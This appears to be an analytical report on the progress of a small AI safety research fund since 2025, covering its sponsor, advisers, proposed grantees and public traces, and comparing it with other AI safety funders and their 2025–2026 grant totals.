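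The funding that Manifund's bulletin lists for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, so Booker's talk of billions in 2027 no longer looks far-fetched. But about two thirds of the increase came from two large funders, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, so the growth does not confirm that small donors outside EA were waiting for a fund like Booker's.

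Booker could get better evidence by asking donors whether they had given to AI safety before and what they would otherwise have done with the money, then comparing the new money with the cost of raising it. A donor who moved $1,000 from the LTFF to Booker's fund would add no new money to the field. This evidence would still not answer Kidd's objection that ARM and Manifund could also present themselves as alternatives to longtermist funds. To answer that, Booker would have to show that people who had ignored a similar appeal for ARM gave to the new fund.

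Kidd was right about who ARM was for. Its managers had meant it partly for friends in the technology industry who were neither effective altruists nor longtermists and had no time to research projects. But ARM was doing little to reach them, as Booker said. As of November 2026, it had posted no updates or grant announcements on its website since the 2023 launch, although it was putting about $2 million into a grant round run by another organization. Nobody seems to have filled the gap that Kidd thought was larger, either. In June 2026, *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (Chen, 2026) still listed a "Givewell for AI safety", named after the charity evaluator GiveWell, as a project for someone to start.

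## What the AI Safety Research Fund has done since its launch

According to Booker, the AI Safety Research Fund had a team, a sponsor, a website and a way to take donations by September 2025. As of December 2026, it is still unclear how much money the fund has raised and whether any of it has gone to researchers.

### Sponsor and milestones

Booker's later prospectus names the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships (IFERS) as the sponsor. The earlier AI Safety Research Fund proposal had reported a conditional offer from Anti Entropy instead. Booker did not explain the change or say whether IFERS had set a similar condition. Because of Anti Entropy's condition, its sponsorship would have implied that some money had arrived, but sponsorship by IFERS may not.

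A copy of the prospectus from December 2025 has six milestones:

- **May–June 2025:** secure the team and advisers (completed)
- **July 2025:** get a fiscal sponsor (completed)
- **August 2025:** launch the website (completed)
- **September 2025:** start accepting donations (completed)
- **October 2025:** distribute the first grants (no mark)
- **December 2025:** publish an impact report (no mark)

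The completed items are all preparations, and the list has no entry for the $25,000 in pledges that Booker had wanted before starting. The lack of completion marks on the other items is only weak evidence that no grants had gone out, because Booker may have stopped editing. The same copy describes one proposed grantee as having no money beyond "the next six months", a period that ended on 1 December 2025, so that passage probably dates from about June 2025.

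### The advisers

Booker ran the fund full time, with one part-time operations adviser who was ready to go full time. The board of advisers, which initially had three members, would recommend projects and approve or reject grants. Kabir Kumar runs AI-Plans.com, whose critique contest Booker had supported in 2023. Seth Herd worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for 23 years before moving to alignment. Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician who studies game theory and collective decisions and leads an AI safety project called SatisfIA.

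Two more advisers had joined by the time of the later prospectus. Cole Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who wants to align AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Pip Foweraker was chief operating officer of Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, and had scaled its operations across dozens of projects. The first three advisers were mainly researchers and organizers, so Foweraker's operations experience was useful to the fund.

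Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart Research, agreed to become an adviser once donations reach $1 million. This fits what Booker had told Neel Nanda on Manifund, that higher-profile advisers were interested if the fund got more money. But $1 million is ten times the fund's initial target, and a new grantmaker most needs respected advisers before it has raised that much.

Herd also advises Aether, the first group on Booker's list of proposed grantees. Booker did not set out a rule on whether advisers could vote on grants to groups they helped, though an adviser who knows a group well can judge its work better than a stranger.

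### The proposed grantees and the donor map

The Manifund proposal named no recipients. In the prospectus, Booker named three that the fund was ready to support immediately:

- **Aether** is an independent group that researches the safety of agents built from large language models.
- **Samuel Gélineau**, a software architect, wants to verify that a neural network will obey a safety rule when it runs, much as a type checker rules out certain errors in a program.
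- **Sandy Fraser**, a software engineer, works on training methods that shape how a model represents chosen concepts internally, and on detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Gélineau and Fraser fit Booker's aim of finding overlooked people. Aether fits less well because it already had $200,000 and advisers from Apollo Research and Google DeepMind.

The starting target of $25,000 would have covered one small grant of $20,000, the maximum under the simpler application, and left $5,000 for the sponsor's fee and all other costs. Gélineau was doing alignment work in his spare time and wanted to do it full time. At about $100,000 a year for one researcher, $20,000 would have paid for roughly ten weeks. If Aether's $200,000 had to last about six months, as Booker's wording suggests, $25,000 would have funded the group for about three weeks, and the fund's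 full $100,000 target would have funded it for three months.

Booker also built a small demonstration of a donor map. It would divide alignment into subfields that a layperson could understand and show researchers the fund wanted to support in each, so that donors could give to a subfield or to a particular researcher. This might well appeal to donors who want to know where their money goes, but it also leaves them some of the work the fund had promised to do for them, and Booker's complaint about Manifund was that it required too much research knowledge. A short list that advisers had already checked would be easier to use than Manifund's open listings, but popular subfields could still get most of the money while the neglected ones that Booker most wanted to support got little.

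### Traces of the fund in 2026

In May 2026 Granted AI, a grant search service, still listed the fund under IFERS, with text copied from the fund's website and a warning that the listing might be out of date. The text describes a selection process different from the two-stage application in the prospectus. Researchers would send links to existing work, and scouts could nominate people and earn places on a leaderboard. The fund would display its chosen projects in a queue and add more once donors had funded those.

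A queue suits a fund with little money because hundreds of people don't have to compete for one grant. But in the prospectus, the fund had promised every applicant an answer by a fixed date, and the copied text gives no date for answering researchers who send in links.

The website also offered donors rewards, apparently in tiers, including input on research priorities, a seat on the advisory board, chances to be a co-author and, near the top, "direct research direction". These rewards are hard to reconcile with Booker's earlier complaint that researchers were changing their ideas to suit a few funders. A large donor to this fund could have had more say over the research than many donors to established funds do.

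Booker intended to publish every grant with the reasons for it, unless the recipient asked for anonymity. Granted AI's copy lists no grants or amounts. AISafety.com's *Funding* (2026), a directory last updated on 19 March, includes several inactive funders but not this fund. The 1 November edition of Manifund's bulletin has a section on smaller and dormant programs, but it does not mention the fund either. These absences suggest that the fund was not well known to people who track AI safety funding, but they do not establish that it had closed or that it had made no grants.

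As of late November 2026, Booker's Manifund profile had no update on the fund. The newest comment, about 11 months old, endorsed someone else's organization. The profile also lists a personal gift of $100 to the AI 2027 team. It shows no incoming grants, but the fund may still have raised money, because donors could have paid it directly by PayPal, Zelle or bank transfer.

Grants from two similarly named funds can easily be mistaken for grants from Booker's fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is an initiative of more than $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. *The Fund For AI Safety* is a separate project at Ashgro, with Kran among its donors. The web address of Booker's fund omits the word "research", which makes the names easier to confuse.

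Booker had warned in the prospectus that the Forum's fund might be unable to make more grants after losing its administrator, the Meridian Institute. The Forum took over managing the fund and announced new grantees in December 2025. But it named none in the first ten months of 2026 and appeared to be winding the fund down.

### Booker's view of other funders, a year later

Booker was right that the LTFF was short of capacity. According to Manifund, the LTFF gave away $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. In August 2026, its managers announced that they were stepping back and closing it. *Closing the LTFF* explained that they had other work that seemed more valuable, and that many of the most exciting grants had created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Booker's explanation for the LTFF's limits, that longtermism put donors off,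 was not among the reasons.

The legal problem could affect Booker's fund too. The LTFF's difficult cases included grants to individuals, and Booker wanted to support individuals and organizations that had not yet incorporated. As the sponsor, IFERS would have to be comfortable with such grants.

The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, resembles what Booker had asked for in several ways. EA Funds gave it a full-time head, a seed grant of about $1 million and a focus on AI. It accepts donations of any size, mostly makes early-stage grants below $150,000, and promises quarterly reports. By 1 November 2026 it had not published any grants and was warning applicants of slow responses, so it had yet to show it could avoid the LTFF's problems.

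In mid-2025 Booker was most optimistic about Longview, but Longview then gave up the public fund closest to Booker's plan. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since August 2022, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page. Longview decided that a public fund needed sustained attention and that its own strength was in advising major donors. The fund raised $1.5 million in 2025, about 3% of the more than $50 million that Longview reported directing that year. If an experienced team with 2,000 donors did not find running a public fund worth its time, a new team would probably find it even harder.

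The closures left ordinary donors with fewer options. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds, had relied on the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund for its own fund on catastrophic risks. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reported that it had approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Some donations from October 2026 onward might therefore wait until 2027. Booker's fund could have used this opening, but Giving What We Can was looking for grantmakers whose past decisions it could examine.

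Booker's description of ARM as barely active in public has proved more accurate. The ARM Fund's *Grants* page later stated that ARM was actively supporting projects and would soon publish details, and some LTFF managers planned to keep making grants through it. ARM had still not published those details by November 2026. It takes public donations, but it had no date for opening applications and funded only projects it found itself. The largest fundraiser on its *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* donation page was a supporter's birthday appeal that had raised $120.

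By 2026, Manifund was seeking some of the same donors as the AI Safety Research Fund, though Booker had thought it was not. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* is aimed at people who can give at least $50,000 a year and care about AI safety but may not know the field well. They can let regrantors choose the projects, so Booker's objection that Manifund demands too much knowledge does not apply to this program. However, $50,000 a year is still far more than most software engineers can give. The program's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund wanted $2–5 million for 2026.

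The appeal also includes a good example of the small, early bets Booker favored. In 2023, regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organization that later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated the original grant like shares in a company and valued it at $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting program had spent. Valuing grants this way provides a common unit for measuring a portfolio, which Booker's plan lacked. But the valuation depends on how much a later funder was willing to pay, and here that funder was Coefficient, whose dominance Booker wanted to reduce.

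Applicants for small grants have gained the most from changes since 2025. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, began making grants at scale in 2026. Its rapid grants have the same $20,000 limit as Booker's small grants. The application takes 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants, worth about $3,000 each. These grants address much of Booker's complaint about slow decisions and neglected newcomers. Coefficient had given BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, so it did not need many small donors to fund them.

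### Where the new money came from

The roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund's bulletin expects for 2026 makes Booker's forecast of billions in 2027 plausible as an amount. That total is somewhat generous, because it includes $1 billion that Coefficient had allocated to catastrophic risks in general. These are some of the funders behind it:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
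|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview | $60 million | $200 million | Major donors |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
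| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Donors of various sizes |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2 million | $4 million | LTFF reserves and public donations |

Very little of this came from small donors. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, the two funders in the bulletin that clearly welcome small gifts, account for about $12 million, or less than 1% of the total, and some of that came from larger donors. Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round in which funders choose whose recommendations to follow, asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000. The bulletin excludes gifts made directly to research groups or campaigns, so small donors' share could be higher.

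Booker's worry that funding depends on a few people still applies. Moskovitz became SFF's second funder in 2026 and provided $29 million of its main round, while Tallinn provided $34 million. Both also put money into Lightcone Commons. An applicant can now approach more funds than in 2025, but the same two donors help fund several of them.

The evidence is better for the wealthy "sub-billionaires" whom Booker hoped to find. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and by August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026. It does not publish its donors' wealth, but its growth shows that a fund can raise large sums without relying on one or two people. Astralis also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and Booker likewise wanted to avoid ties to those companies. However, its donors were not necessarily new to the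 cause. Manifund observed in its July bulletin that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

The next large source of money is likely to be the AI industry. *Closing the LTFF* describes funders preparing to distribute billions of dollars from AI company employees. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy of all kinds, with much of the early spending on making the transition to advanced AI go well. Booker had instead hoped for money from the general public and wanted funders to keep their distance from the industry.
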